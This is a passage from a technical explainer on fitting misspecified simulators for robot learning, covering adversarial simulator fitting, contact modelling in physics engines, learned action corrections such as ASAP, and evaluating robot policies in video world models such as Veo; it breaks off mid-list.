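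Ross and Bagnell report most results as curves. In both hovering tests, the iterative procedure reached good performance with all three exploration distributions, while Batch did so with only one. The iterative procedure also beat Batch on the funnel with every distribution. Abbeel's method improved at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to the lack of expert flights after the first round.

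In the hovering tests, the expert controller used a linear approximation of the true dynamics, computed exactly at the hover point. The iterative procedure eventually outperformed it with another linear model. Noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from the hover point, into states where the expert's approximation was less accurate and the learned model fitted better. Both models came from the same misspecified family, so the improvement came from choosing a better member of that family.

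These models were also regularised, with a penalty whose weight shrank as the data set grew. Of the two penalties described for the heater, this resembles the one that more data can overcome. The remaining error came from the models being linear.

### Simulator exploitation

In the machine example, the planner chose effort 10 because the frictionless line overstates output most at the highest effort, and a planner that maximises predicted gain tends to choose options that the simulator overrates. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call this simulator exploitation in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. They note that a simulator may be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. Stronger optimisation makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find such a transition.

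They propose to fit the simulator by means of a game. One player chooses a policy, trying to make the gap between its real value and its simulated value as large as possible. The other player chooses the simulator from the model family, trying to make this largest gap as small as possible. In symbols, the objective is

min over simulators *M̂* of max over policies π of |*V*π(*M*) − *V*π(*M̂*)|

where *M* is the real system and *V*π is the expected total reward of policy π.

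Searching over all policies for the largest gap takes a lot of computation, so Dann and colleagues define a second learning problem, called the Error-MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a system with states, actions and rewards.) The Error-MDP has the same states, actions and transitions as the real system, but the reward for each step is the simulator's prediction error at that step. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore find a policy that accumulates large errors. The procedure uses this policy to collect real data, refits the simulator and repeats. The loop resembles Ross and Bagnell's, except that the policy collecting the data is trained to produce large errors instead of good performance.

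The paper calls the relation between the two problems a duality, but the theorem shows only that the largest value gap can't exceed a constant times the highest total reward in the Error-MDP. A policy can accumulate large prediction errors that hardly affect its value. Dann and colleagues' example of an irrelevant detail is a television showing static in the background. Their original objective ignores it, but a policy rewarded for prediction error could spend its time watching the static if no simulator in the family can reproduce it.

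They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, each with a state described by 3 to 23 numbers. Each task had sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground or a joint at its limit, where the dynamics change sharply. The initial data contained few samples from them. Compared with a standard fit to the initial data, the method reduced the prediction error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20.

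On the pendulum, the error in sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076. Dann and colleagues interpret this as the model reallocating its capacity. On the other four tasks, the average error also fell, by a factor of 1.35 to 1.73. Since the standard fit received no new data from the sensitive regions, part of the gain probably comes from better coverage rather than the new objective. That part corrects regime shift, and Ross and Bagnell's procedure might also have achieved some of it.

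In a second experiment, the baseline could collect its own data. Each method had a million steps in the real environment (again a simulated one) to learn a simulator, and a new policy then trained entirely inside it. The policy came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks when the simulator was learned with the game-based method, but failed on three of them when the simulator was fitted for predictive accuracy on data from a reward-seeking policy.

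Applying the method to a physical helicopter would be harder. The five-task comparison assumed that the experimenter could start the system in any state, and the method is designed to send the system to the states where its simulator is least accurate.

Dann and colleagues prove that the average value gap over the adversary's policies shrinks towards a level determined by the best fit any simulator in the family can achieve on those policies, so misspecification remains in this theory too. They describe their objective as a "selection rule" that chooses a more useful member of the family when none is correct.

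### Fitting a simulator for performance

Even a simulator that predicts the value of every policy fairly well may rank the best ones wrongly. *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL* (Anand, Sawant et al., 2025) proposes adjusting the simulator directly for the real performance of the policy trained in it. An inner loop trains a policy in the simulator. An outer loop tries that policy in the real system and changes the simulator's parameters in the direction that should improve the next policy's real performance.

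To find that direction, the outer loop must compute how the trained policy would change if the simulator's parameters changed slightly. Once training has converged, small changes to the policy no longer improve its simulated performance. This condition links the policy to the simulator's parameters, so the implicit function theorem, a standard result in calculus, gives a formula for how the policy changes with them. The outer loop then uses data from the real system to determine which policy changes are improvements.

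The simulator can be inaccurate as long as the best action in each state is the same in the simulator as in reality. Several simulators may meet this condition, and Anand and colleagues suggest choosing the most accurate of them.

*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) added a test on a simulated quadcopter that had to hover at a given point. The simulator used half the quadcopter's true mass of 33 grams, and a policy trained there hovered in the wrong place. After the outer loop adjusted the simulator, the policy was close to optimal, although the fitted mass still differed from the true one. Training the policy further on the "real" quadcopter also reduced the gap. That quadcopter was a second copy of the same simulator, so the model family contained the true system, and the test is weak evidence about misspecification.

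The table applies these objectives to the machine. All slopes come from the same family of lines through the origin, except in the last row. An error is the predicted output minus the real output.

| Goal of the fit | Slope | Error at effort 2 | Error at effort 10 | Effort chosen | Real net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate output, efforts 0 to 4 | 0.566 | −0.05 | +1.33 | 10 | −0.67 |
| Accurate output, pool after one round | 0.440 | −0.30 | +0.07 | 0 | 0 |
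| Smallest worst-case value gap, efforts 0 to 10 | 0.464 | −0.25 | +0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Best real performance, then accuracy on 0 to 4 | just under 0.5 | −0.18 | +0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate output, with friction in the family | not a line | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.20 |

The other three straight lines all avoid the loss. Each has a larger error at effort 2 than the original fit and a smaller one at effort 10. Even the fit for real performance can't reach the gain of 0.20, because no slope makes effort 2.8 look best. Anand and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that the best policy may be out of reach if the simulator family is not expressive enough.

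### Two fitting rules, two answers

The objectives so far have used different kinds of data. But under misspecification, two rules can converge to different answers even when both aim at the same quantity with unlimited data. *Temporal-Difference Calibration of Black-Box Simulators* (Zeng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for simulators that predict the long-run value of a fixed policy.

An operator who sees only single steps of the real system never observes its long-run value, and so cannot directly choose the parameters that bring the simulated values closest to the real ones in Tuo and Wu's least-squares sense. Temporal-difference calibration instead checks the simulator for consistency from one step to the next. It takes the reward just observed, adds the discounted value that the simulator predicts for the next state, and subtracts the value it predicts for the current state. It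 then sets the parameters so that this difference averages to zero, after weighting each state by how strongly its predicted value responds to the parameters.

Suppose a shop earns 1 on a good day and 0 on a bad day, each day is equally likely to be good or bad, and the discount factor is 0.9. The long-run value is 5.5 from a good day and 4.5 from a bad one. A simulator with one parameter θ predicts θ for a good day and 2θ for a bad day, which is wrong for every θ. Least squares on the true values gives θ = 2.9, while the temporal-difference rule gives θ = 1.05. More data would only make both estimates more precise.

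If the simulator predicted 11θ and 9θ instead, the family would contain the true values, and both rules would give θ = 0.5. Zeng and colleagues prove that the rules agree whenever the family contains the true values and each rule has a unique solution. They also prove that when the family doesn't contain the true values, the error of the temporal-difference fit is at most a constant multiple of the smallest error possible within the family. For the shop, their formula gives an upper limit of 5.7 for this multiple, and the actual value is 1.7.

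Misspecification can also make the fit look more certain than it is. Zeng and colleagues find that a standard resampling method for computing confidence intervals during calibration works with a correct simulator but can fail with a misspecified one if the data come from one continuous run of the system. In their two-state example, a correlation of 0.8 between successive states would make the computed standard error a third of what it should be.

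A second calculation, run alongside the calibration, can reduce the remaining error. It estimates the difference between the real and the calibrated values as a weighted sum of features chosen by the analyst. This is a discrepancy term like Kennedy and O'Hagan's, but for long-run values instead of outputs. If the features can express the difference exactly, the corrected values become exact as data accumulate. If they only repeat the ways the simulator's own parameters can change its predictions, the correction is zero, so the analyst has to add something the original family could not express.

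### When moving the bias is enough

A new objective or new data can sometimes stop a bias from affecting which policy is chosen, even though the bias remains. The straight line for the heater was wrong at every setting and still led to the right choice. Anand and colleagues argue that, in theory, a simulation of any stochastic system can be adjusted so that its best policy is also best in reality. This requires enough freedom in the simulator's dynamics or reward, which the machine's single slope did not provide.

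A simulator fitted this way suits a particular use. In Zeng and colleagues' method, the calibrated parameters depend on the policy, the discount factor and the states the policy visits. The quadcopter's fitted mass was good enough for hovering at a point, but an engineer who used it to calculate how heavy a camera the aircraft could carry would get the wrong answer.

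## A legged robot on the ground: softened contact and learned corrections

A legged robot moves by pushing against the ground, and it is hard to simulate a foot landing, slipping or lifting off. Robot simulators compute this contact with a physics engine, a program that applies the laws of mechanics to a set of bodies many times per simulated second. Most engines simplify contact to make it faster to compute. The resulting error remains even when the simulator has exactly the right values for the robot's mass and the floor's friction.

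### Why engines soften contact

At each time step, the engine knows where every body is, how fast it is moving and what the motors are doing. It still has to find the contact forces. If the foot and the floor are perfectly rigid, these forces must obey two rules. The first is that bodies do not overlap. At every point where the foot could touch the floor, there is either a gap and no force, or a force and no gap:

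gap ≥ 0, force ≥ 0, gap × force = 0

The second is Coulomb friction. The sideways force can be at most the friction coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. Below that limit the foot sticks, and at the limit it slides.

The engine has to solve for all contact points together, because a force at one point changes the motion at the others. A robot with two feet and four contact points on each has 2⁸ = 256 combinations of touching and not touching. If each touching point can also stick or slide, there are 3⁸ = 6,561. Solvers don't try them all, but the problem still takes a lot of computation. The solution can also change abruptly, because a slight change in the foot's angle can change which edge lands first.

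Engineers can instead treat the floor as a very stiff spring that pushes back harder the deeper the foot sinks. This removes the either-or choice, but simulating a stiff spring requires very short time steps.

MuJoCo, a physics engine popular for training robot policies, keeps the constraint but relaxes it, so that a little force can coexist with a little overlap. Each time step then has a unique solution that the engine can find quickly. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, give the approximate rule for the acceleration *a* at a contact point, measured away from the floor:

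*a* ≈ *d* × (−*k*δ − *bv*) + (1 − *d*) × *a*₀

- δ is the gap, which is negative when the foot has sunk into the floor.
- *v* is the speed at which the gap is growing.
- *k* and *b* are the stiffness and damping, which the user sets.
- *a*₀ is the acceleration the point would have without contact.
- *d* is a number close to 1 that blends the two cases.

For a body at rest, *a* and *v* are zero and *a*₀ is gravity. With *d* at 0.95 and a stiffness of 3,300, the body sits a negligible 0.16 millimetres below the surface. It sinks much further on impact. With the same stiffness, *d* at 1 and a damping of 45, a body that lands flat at 1 metre per second sinks about 1.1 centimetres, takes 22 milliseconds to stop and bounces back at roughly a third of its landing speed. In tests by Acosta and colleagues, these stiffness and damping values best matched MuJoCo to a real acrylic cube. The real cube's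 restitution, the fraction of its speed kept in a bounce, was only about an eighth.

Acosta and colleagues call this softening regularisation. It smooths the forces at every time step, whatever the parameter values, whereas the penalty in the heater example pulled the fitted slope towards zero. A wrong mass is a separate fault, which an engineer can correct by weighing the robot. More calibration data can help to choose a better stiffness, but they don't change the contact rule.

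*Physical AI*, a survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), points out that calibrated soft contact can describe a rubber fingertip better than rigid contact. But in tasks such as fitting a peg into a tight hole, softening may let the simulated part slide into place where the real part would jam.

### 550 cube tosses and 22 jumps

Acosta and colleagues compared three engines with recordings of real impacts. Drake uses a nonlinear spring and damper, similar to the stiff floor. MuJoCo uses the relaxed constraint. Bullet, which began as an engine for computer graphics, keeps contact rigid but solves it iteratively, and it may stop at a fixed number of iterations before the solution converges.

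The first data set contained 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The cube's mass and dimensions were known, so they could not explain a mismatch between the simulated and real tosses. For each engine, an optimiser searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that gave the smallest average error over all the tosses.

| Engine | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error (degrees) | Fitted friction coefficient |
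|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5 | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7 | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.36 |

Acosta and colleagues consider this surprisingly good, and for most tosses the simulated cube followed the real one closely. With only three adjustable parameters and 550 tosses, sampling noise should be small, so the table shows roughly the best each engine could do with these parameters. Shorter time steps did not improve any engine's predictions.

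The fitted friction coefficients have the same problem as the efficiency of the frictionless machine. Acosta and colleagues measured the real coefficient for acrylic on wood by tilting the surface until the cube slid, and got 0.18. The three engines needed 0.10, 0.22 and 0.36 to reproduce the same tosses. The highest value, Bullet's, is twice the measured one. Each fitted value partly compensates for that engine's other errors in modeling impacts, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the real friction.

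The simulators still failed to reproduce some motions. Drake and Bullet made the cube bounce too little, so it sometimes slid where the real cube bounced, and came to rest on a different face. MuJoCo made it bounce more, but its impacts were too soft and lasted too long. Adjusting the parameters could fix this for a single toss, but no change improved MuJoCo's average over all tosses. The engines also all got several of the same tosses wrong. In many of these, an edge or corner struck the table while sliding, though Acosta and colleagues found no property that clearly distinguished them from the rest.

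The second data set came from 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues started each simulation just before landing, applied the motor torques recorded on the real robot and compared the next 50 milliseconds. They left out Bullet because it could not represent the inertia of Cassie's motors and gearboxes. Drake and MuJoCo both predicted the vertical motion of the robot's body well. MuJoCo, the least accurate engine for the cube, had the lower error here, 30.0 against Drake's 38.0 on a weighted scale. The two engines also used slightly different models of the legs, so this result doesn't prove that MuJoCo's contact model suits Cassie better.

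When the robot landed on the rear of its feet, the simulations had large errors no matter how the contact parameters were set. The real robot twisted a little around the point of landing, and the simulated one twisted much more. Acosta and colleagues suggest that this is because a real foot touches the floor over a patch, which can resist twisting, while both engines represented contact as forces at single points. If so, raising the friction coefficient would not help, because a force at a point exerts no torque about that point.

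For the other landings, a wide range of contact parameters worked about equally well, and Acosta and colleagues conclude that extensive calibration of contact is unnecessary. That conclusion covers 50 milliseconds of motion with recorded torques. A policy trained in the simulator chooses its own torques over many seconds, and it may learn to exploit a simulator artefact, as described for the helicopter. *Physical AI* recommends replaying successful simulated motions with shorter time steps, stricter solver settings and slightly different contact parameters, and discarding any that then fail. This detects motions that depend on numerical details, but it would not detect the missing resistance to twisting, because the simulator omits it at every time step.

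### Staying inside the family: identification and randomisation

The mildest remedy is calibration, which roboticists call system identification. An engineer replays recorded commands in the simulator and adjusts masses, motor gains and friction coefficients until the simulated motion matches the real robot's. This can correct a wrong mass, but it can't add a contact patch to a simulated foot that touches the floor only at points.

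Domain randomisation trains the policy in many simulators whose parameters vary over a range, instead of looking for one best simulator. The goal is to find the policy π that maximises the average of *J*(π; ξ), where *J* is the expected total reward and ξ is a set of parameter values drawn from the range.

As the frictionless machine shows, this can't fix an error that every simulated machine shares. Suppose an engineer trains a policy on simulated machines with efficiencies spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.65. On average, a unit of effort produces 0.55 units of work and costs 0.5, so the policy again chooses the maximum effort of 10 and loses 0.67 on the real machine. The true efficiency is at the upper end of the range, but every simulated machine's output rises in a straight line, so the policy is never trained on one where more effort stops being worthwhile.

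Randomisation still works well for many legged robots. *Physical AI* reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots without further training when developers combine randomisation with learned models of the motors. An ordinary walking gait can apparently tolerate a good deal of error in the contact forces. If the randomised range is too wide, the policy becomes cautious, and including the true value doesn't help if almost none of the simulators are close to it. Some policies partly avoid this problem by estimating current conditions, such as a heavy load, from the robot's recent motion and adjusting to them.

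Acosta and colleagues add that developers rarely randomise contact parameters other than friction. They suspect that when transfers succeed, it is partly because the engines already simulate impacts fairly accurately.

### ASAP: correcting the actions

Caution is a serious handicap for a robot that has to jump. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) wanted the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 metres tall, to imitate athletic movements such as a basketball player's fadeaway jump shot. They trained the first policies in IsaacGym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. Acosta and colleagues had considered IsaacGym for their impact tests but left it out because users could not then change how soft its contacts were, and without that adjustment it matched their data poorly.

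A common way to go beyond the engine's family is to learn residual dynamics, a neural network that adds a correction to the predicted next state. This is Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term applied at every time step. ASAP puts the correction somewhere else, in the action:

- learned residual dynamics: next state = simulator(state, action) + correction
- ASAP: next state = simulator(state, action + correction)

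In both cases the correction depends on the state and the action. At effort 4, the frictionless simulator with the true efficiency of 0.65 predicts an output of 2.6, but the real output is 2.17. Residual dynamics would subtract 0.43 from the prediction. ASAP's kind of correction would lower the effort to 3.33 before it reaches the simulator, which would then predict 0.65 × 3.33, or about 2.17.

The method has five steps:

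1. Convert videos of people into movements the robot's body can perform, and train a policy in simulation to follow each one.
2. Run these policies on the real robot, recording its commands and, with motion-capture cameras and onboard sensors, its movements.
3. Start the simulated robot in each recorded state, give it the recorded command plus a correction, and train the correction by reinforcement learning to make the simulated robot end up where the real one did. A penalty keeps the corrections small.
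4. Freeze the correction inside the simulator and train the policies further there.
5. Run the new policies on the real robot without the correction.

Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulator that overestimates the strength of the motors, so the simulated robot can jump and the real one cannot. The learned correction weakens the commands to the legs until the simulated robot fails as well. A policy trained further in this simulator has to find a way to jump with weak motors. The correction must be removed on the real robot, because the real motors are already weak and the correction would weaken the commands to them too.

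Gao and colleagues also tried a shortcut that skips the further training. If the correction shows how the real robot distorts each command, one should be able to calculate the command that gives the intended result after the distortion. Both versions of this calculation tracked the movements worse than the original policy. They account for only one step ahead, and their commands soon take the robot into states that the correction's data doesn't cover.

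Passing the correction through the engine ensures that the next state still obeys the engine's mechanics, so the correction can't, for example, move a foot straight through the floor. ASAP can represent more dynamics than the original engine, but passing the correction through the engine also limits what it can express. While the robot is in the air, no joint command can change the path of its centre of mass, so a correction to the commands could not represent air resistance.

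### How much the correction gained

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which another simulator stood in for the real world. Gao and colleagues trained policies in IsaacGym and tested them in IsaacSim and Genesis on 43 movements rated easy, medium or hard. They compared ASAP with an uncorrected policy, with system identification and with learned residual dynamics. System identification could adjust the position of the robot's centre of mass, the mass of its base and the control gains of its 23 joints.

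The first two columns of numbers below show how far the simulated body was from the recorded one after IsaacGym replayed one second of commands from the other simulator. The last two show how far the retrained policies deviated from the hard movements. All errors are averages in millimetres.

| Method | Replay, IsaacSim | Replay, Genesis | Hard movements, IsaacSim | Hard movements, Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
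| No correction | 80.8 | 82.5 | 148 | 175 |
| System identification | 77.6 | 76.5 | 165 | 186 |
| Learned residual dynamics | 68.1 | 50.2 | 137 | 190 |
| ASAP | 37.9 | 36.9 | 129 | 129 |

System identification reduced the replay error by only 4% and 7%, so very little of the gap came from the parameters it could adjust. On the hard movements, policies retrained with the identified parameters did worse than policies that weren't retrained. ASAP made almost no difference to the replay error after a quarter of a second in IsaacSim (19.9 against 19.5 without correction), but it more than halved the error after one second because it kept small errors from building up.

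A policy tested in the simulator it was trained in still missed the hard movements by 116 millimetres, because the movements are difficult. Only the error above 116 millimetres comes from the difference between simulators. ASAP cut this excess from 32 to 13 millimetres in IsaacSim and from 59 to 13 in Genesis. Training the correction on 43,000 samples instead of 4,300 reduced the retrained policy's error by only another 0.65%.

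In the one-second replays, learned residual dynamics reproduced the robot's posture slightly better than ASAP did, ignoring the position of the body as a whole. But the policies trained with them completed only two thirds of the hard movements in IsaacSim, while ASAP's completed all of them. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, with errors that compound over time. Errors fell as the weight of ASAP's penalty rose to 0.1, but above that the replay error grew again because the penalty suppressed corrections needed to match the data.

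There is less evidence comparing ASAP with randomisation. All the policies had some randomisation in their initial training, so it was not tested as a separate method in the main tests. In an additional test, Gao and colleagues retrained a policy with random noise added to its actions and ran it in Genesis. ASAP's error was 126 millimetres, lower than that of the best policy trained with noise, which the paper gives as 150 in the text and 173 in a figure caption. This fits what ASAP's correction had learned, since its largest changes were at the ankles and knees and differed between left and right, a pattern that uniform noise doesn't have.

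On the real G1, the method would have needed more than 400 recorded movements to correct all 23 joints. The motors overheated during athletic movements and two robots broke, so Gao and colleagues recorded 100 movements and corrected only the four ankle joints, where a mechanical linkage makes the robot hard to model. The tracking error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a one-legged celebration that was not in the correction's training data.

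The second result is more interesting, because a correction that had only memorised the recorded movements would not have helped with a new one. But on the real robot, Gao and colleagues compared ASAP only with the uncorrected policy, and on just two movements, so it is unknown whether ASAP beats system identification or randomisation there. The simulator tests can't settle this, since IsaacSim and Genesis are also physics engines and may share simplifications with IsaacGym.

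### Neural Fidelity Calibration: parameters and the remainder

ASAP leaves the engine's parameters alone and lets one correction absorb every kind of error. Yu and Liu (2025), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, estimate wrong parameters and missing effects separately. They write the real next state as

next state = *f*(state, action) + *g*(state, action) + noise

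where *f* is the simulator with adjustable physical parameters, such as masses and friction, and *g* is what they call residual fidelity. Residual fidelity has two parts. One is the difference in motion that remains when the simulator has the right parameters. The other is the error in the robot's map of the terrain, since a depth camera may misjudge the height of snow or wet grass. Yu and Liu (2026) revised the method under the same title and replaced the original diffusion model with flow matching, the technique that FMCPE uses to correct inferred parameters.

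A neural network first learns from a large number of simulated runs in which the parameters, the errors in motion and the errors in the map are known. On the real robot, a detector compares recent movement with normal movement. When it finds an anomaly, the network uses the last two seconds of data to produce many plausible combinations of parameters and residual errors. Each combination configures one simulator, and the policy trains briefly in all of them at once. A round takes 0.2 seconds. If the combinations vary so much that the policy would learn little, a second learned policy narrows their spread.

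The residual part is less flexible than it looks in the formula for *g*. In simulated training, Yu and Liu represent errors in motion as a constant offset and a noise level for each group of quantities, within limits they choose. For example, the offset for linear velocity is at most 0.1 for every robot. The network can revise its estimate at the next anomaly, but unlike ASAP's correction, it doesn't learn how the error depends on the state.

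Yu and Liu trained policies for five robots in the Genesis simulator and tested them in another simulator, MuJoCo, on flat and rough ground. Leaving out residual fidelity lowered the score in all ten combinations of robot and terrain. The drop ranged from 0.03 for a humanoid to 0.34 for a four-legged robot on a normalised scale.

The real-world tests used a wheeled robot, the Jackal, with a broken front-left axle. It had to drive a figure-eight course, nine times in each of seven settings. Every controller succeeded on all the laboratory floors. The three outdoor settings, with snow, mud and wet grass, separated them:

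| Version of the method | Outdoor success | Successful runs out of 27 | Orientation jerk (rad/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained further on real data alone | 26% | 7 | 26.99 |
| Physical parameters only | 52% | 14 | 8.49 |
| Parameters and residual fidelity | 70% | 19 | 3.19 |

Orientation jerk measures how abruptly the robot's turning and tilting change. The increase from 7 successes to 19 is too large to be chance, but the increase from 14 to 19 with residual fidelity could be chance, given so few runs. The large fall in jerk makes a real effect more likely. It doesn't show which part of residual fidelity was responsible, because the version with parameters only also treated the robot's faulty terrain map as accurate.

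The parameter estimates made physical sense. The network estimated the front-left wheel's damping at about zero, as expected for a wheel disconnected from its motor. The simulator had no parameter for a broken axle, but the damping parameter could imitate one closely enough to be useful. The residual estimates are harder to check because nobody knows their true values outdoors. Yu and Liu also acknowledge that there may be more than one way to divide the effects in a short recording between the parameters and the residual. The same problem arose with friction in O'Hagan's machine, where it was solved only by using outside knowledge about friction.

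### What the calibration data would have to cover

According to *Physical AI*, system identification cannot repair a model that leaves out the twisting of a cable or the give of a soft gripper pad, because "no value" of the simulator's parameters makes up for the omission. Learned corrections can represent such effects, but the survey warns that they may fit the data for the wrong reason. A correction trained on one set of movements can absorb a calibration error from elsewhere in the system and then fail when the movements change.

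SimOpt repeatedly adjusts a range of simulator parameters until simulated runs of the current policy match real ones. The survey also warns that a simulator fitted to one policy's behaviour can remain wrong in states that policy never reaches. The same must apply to ASAP, which collects its real data with the policies it is about to replace. For example, a correction learned from a log of the machine at efforts from 0 to 4 can turn an effort of 4 into 3.33. At effort 10 the right correction is −3.33, five times as large as at effort 4, but the log has no data there. Repeating the cycle with each retrained policy, as Ross and Bagnell did for the helicopter, would fill such gaps in the states the new policies reach.

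Broader data would have to include the conditions that reveal each mechanism. *Physical AI* notes that ordinary recordings often miss these, since slow movements reveal little about how fast the motors can respond, or a grip that never slips about sliding friction. Different combinations of motor strength, load and control gain can also produce almost the same movement. The survey therefore recommends recording fast reversals to test the motors, controlled pushes to measure friction and lifts with a load to measure inertia. It also recommends including the behaviours that later policies are likely to try.

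The 22 recordings of Cassie's jumps included almost no foot slips, so almost any friction coefficient fitted them. For a robot like the G1, the recordings would need to include slips, landings on the heel and on the edge of the foot, different floors and extra loads. They would also need to span a range of motor temperatures, because motors respond differently as they warm up and wear.

Some of these recordings should be kept out of the fit and used to test it. *Physical AI* recommends testing a calibrated simulator at speeds, loads and contact points that the calibration data did not include. If new parameter values remove the error there without bringing it back elsewhere, the parameters were at fault. If no values do, the simulator lacks a mechanism that engineers then have to identify. The survey gives a hypothetical example of a robot that stalls when it opens a kitchen drawer, although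 the simulated drawer opens easily. Engineers pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and discover a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer does not have. Once they add both to the simulator's equations, ordinary calibration can find the right values.

Such tests are expensive with a humanoid because the slips and bad landings that would reveal the most about contact are also the most likely to damage the robot. Gao and colleagues broke two robots even though they chose their five real-world movements partly for safety.

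## Robot policies tested in video models, with real trials as a correction

A physics engine contains only the mechanisms its designers wrote into it, which is why the simulated kitchen drawer lacked a soft-close damper. A video model learns such mechanisms from recordings. Developers train a large neural network on videos until it can continue a scene plausibly, then train it further on recordings of robots so that the scene follows the robot's commands. Nobody has to write equations for cloth, crumbs or a sticking drawer, but the model learns only from what the recordings show.

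### How a video model replaces the robot

An action-conditioned video model takes recent camera images and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that the cameras would record during those movements. A test of a policy runs as follows:

1. An engineer photographs a real scene with the robot's cameras and gives the policy the images and an instruction, such as putting a banana in a bowl.
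2. The policy chooses its movements for the next second or so.
3. The video model generates the images that follow from these movements.
4. The policy treats the generated images as real ones and chooses its next movements, and the loop continues until time runs out.
5. A person or another AI model watches the finished video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) points out that engineers can control the starting positions in such a loop, reset the scene quickly and run many tests safely. The paper also reports that in earlier video models, the robot's pose drifts, artefacts accumulate and fine details disappear over long sequences. Each generated image is the input for the next, so errors build up as they did in the six-hour heater simulation.

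Unlike the heater's straight line, a video model has so many parameters that some setting of them can imitate almost any motion a camera can record, so engineers tend to suspect the training data when its predictions are wrong. But if the model receives only a photograph of a closed box, no setting will let it predict whether the robot can lift the box, because the photograph doesn't show the weight.

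### Imagined successes

Most robot recordings show people demonstrating a task by remote control, and demonstrations usually succeed. A video model that has seen few failed grasps may therefore generate a successful one even when the gripper is in the wrong place. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *VLAW*. They started with Ctrl-World, a video model trained on the large DROID collection of robot recordings, and trained one copy further on expert demonstrations of five tasks. They trained another copy on both the demonstrations and recordings of a policy's own attempts, including its failures. Both copies generated video from the commands recorded in 50 real clips of the robot handling an object.

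| Further training data | Successes predicted in 30 successful clips | Successes predicted in 20 failed clips | Predicted success rate (real rate: 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 28 | 11 | 78% |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 | 1 | 54% |

The two copies belong to the same model family, so the first copy's false successes came from its data. This is regime shift, as in the heater example, and it becomes a residual bias if developers freeze the model after training it on the demonstrations. The second copy also had more data in total, but more data alone would probably have helped with both kinds of clip, and the second copy did slightly worse on the successful ones. Guo and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 50 clips out of the training data, so the copy trained on the policy's attempts may look better here than it would on new recordings.

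### Eight policies in the Veo simulator

A larger comparison with real robots found an error in the opposite direction. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to continue four camera views at once from a robot's planned poses. The researchers used it to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy, which controls a two-armed robot from images and written instructions. They also ran more than 1,600 real trials.

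The first comparison used familiar conditions and covered five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos, and others were in Spanish. Each simulated attempt started from real images of the scene and lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones, but the predicted rates were too low. A developer could use the simulator to choose among the versions, but not to check whether the chosen one succeeds nine times in ten. The versions are variants of the same model, so the simulator's errors probably affect them in similar ways. Policies that move very differently from one another could be harder to rank.

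Choromanski and colleagues then changed the scenes. They edited the starting image with an image generator, had a version of Veo fill in the other three camera views, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions. They made four kinds of change:

- a coloured cloth as a new background
- a small soft toy as a distraction
- a large soft toy as a distraction
- an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle

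For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would affect its success rate least, the background more and the unfamiliar object most. Real trials broadly confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. The correlation is weak evidence on its own, because four unrelated pairs of numbers would show one at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven.

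They also measured ranking errors with mean maximum rank violation. For each condition, this score takes the largest real difference in success rate among the pairs the simulator ranks in the wrong order, then averages these differences. A perfect ranking scores 0, and the simulator scored 0.06. With four conditions, one wrongly ordered pair whose real success rates differ by 12 percentage points would produce this score. The predicted success rates were again too low.

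A further comparison tested five versions of the policy under each kind of change. Predictions tracked the real results well for the background and toy changes. With unfamiliar objects, every version did badly, so there was little difference to predict. The videos still helped explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best policy reached for a banana, an object from its training data.

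The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand after being told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The policy did the same in real scenes with props. These examples show that the simulator can reveal real dangers, but not how many it misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

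An excess of successful demonstrations explains the false successes in Ctrl-World much better than the low success rates in Veo, since it would make predicted rates too high. Choromanski and colleagues report that Veo has difficulty with contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. A glitch like this can spoil an attempt that would have succeeded in reality. They expect more varied recordings of contact to fix such faults, but they haven't tested this. The model's design could also be part of the cause. Veo compresses video before generating it, and if the compression loses the fine details of a grasp, more recordings may not restore them.

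### Training the policy on imagined attempts

Guo and colleagues went on to train a policy with their video model. The tasks were stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. The policy was π0.5, a large pre-trained model that they had first trained on 25 demonstrations per task. Each round had five steps:

1. Run the policy 50 times on each task with the real robot.
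2. Train the video model further on these recordings, mixed with the original DROID data so that it does not overfit to the small new set.
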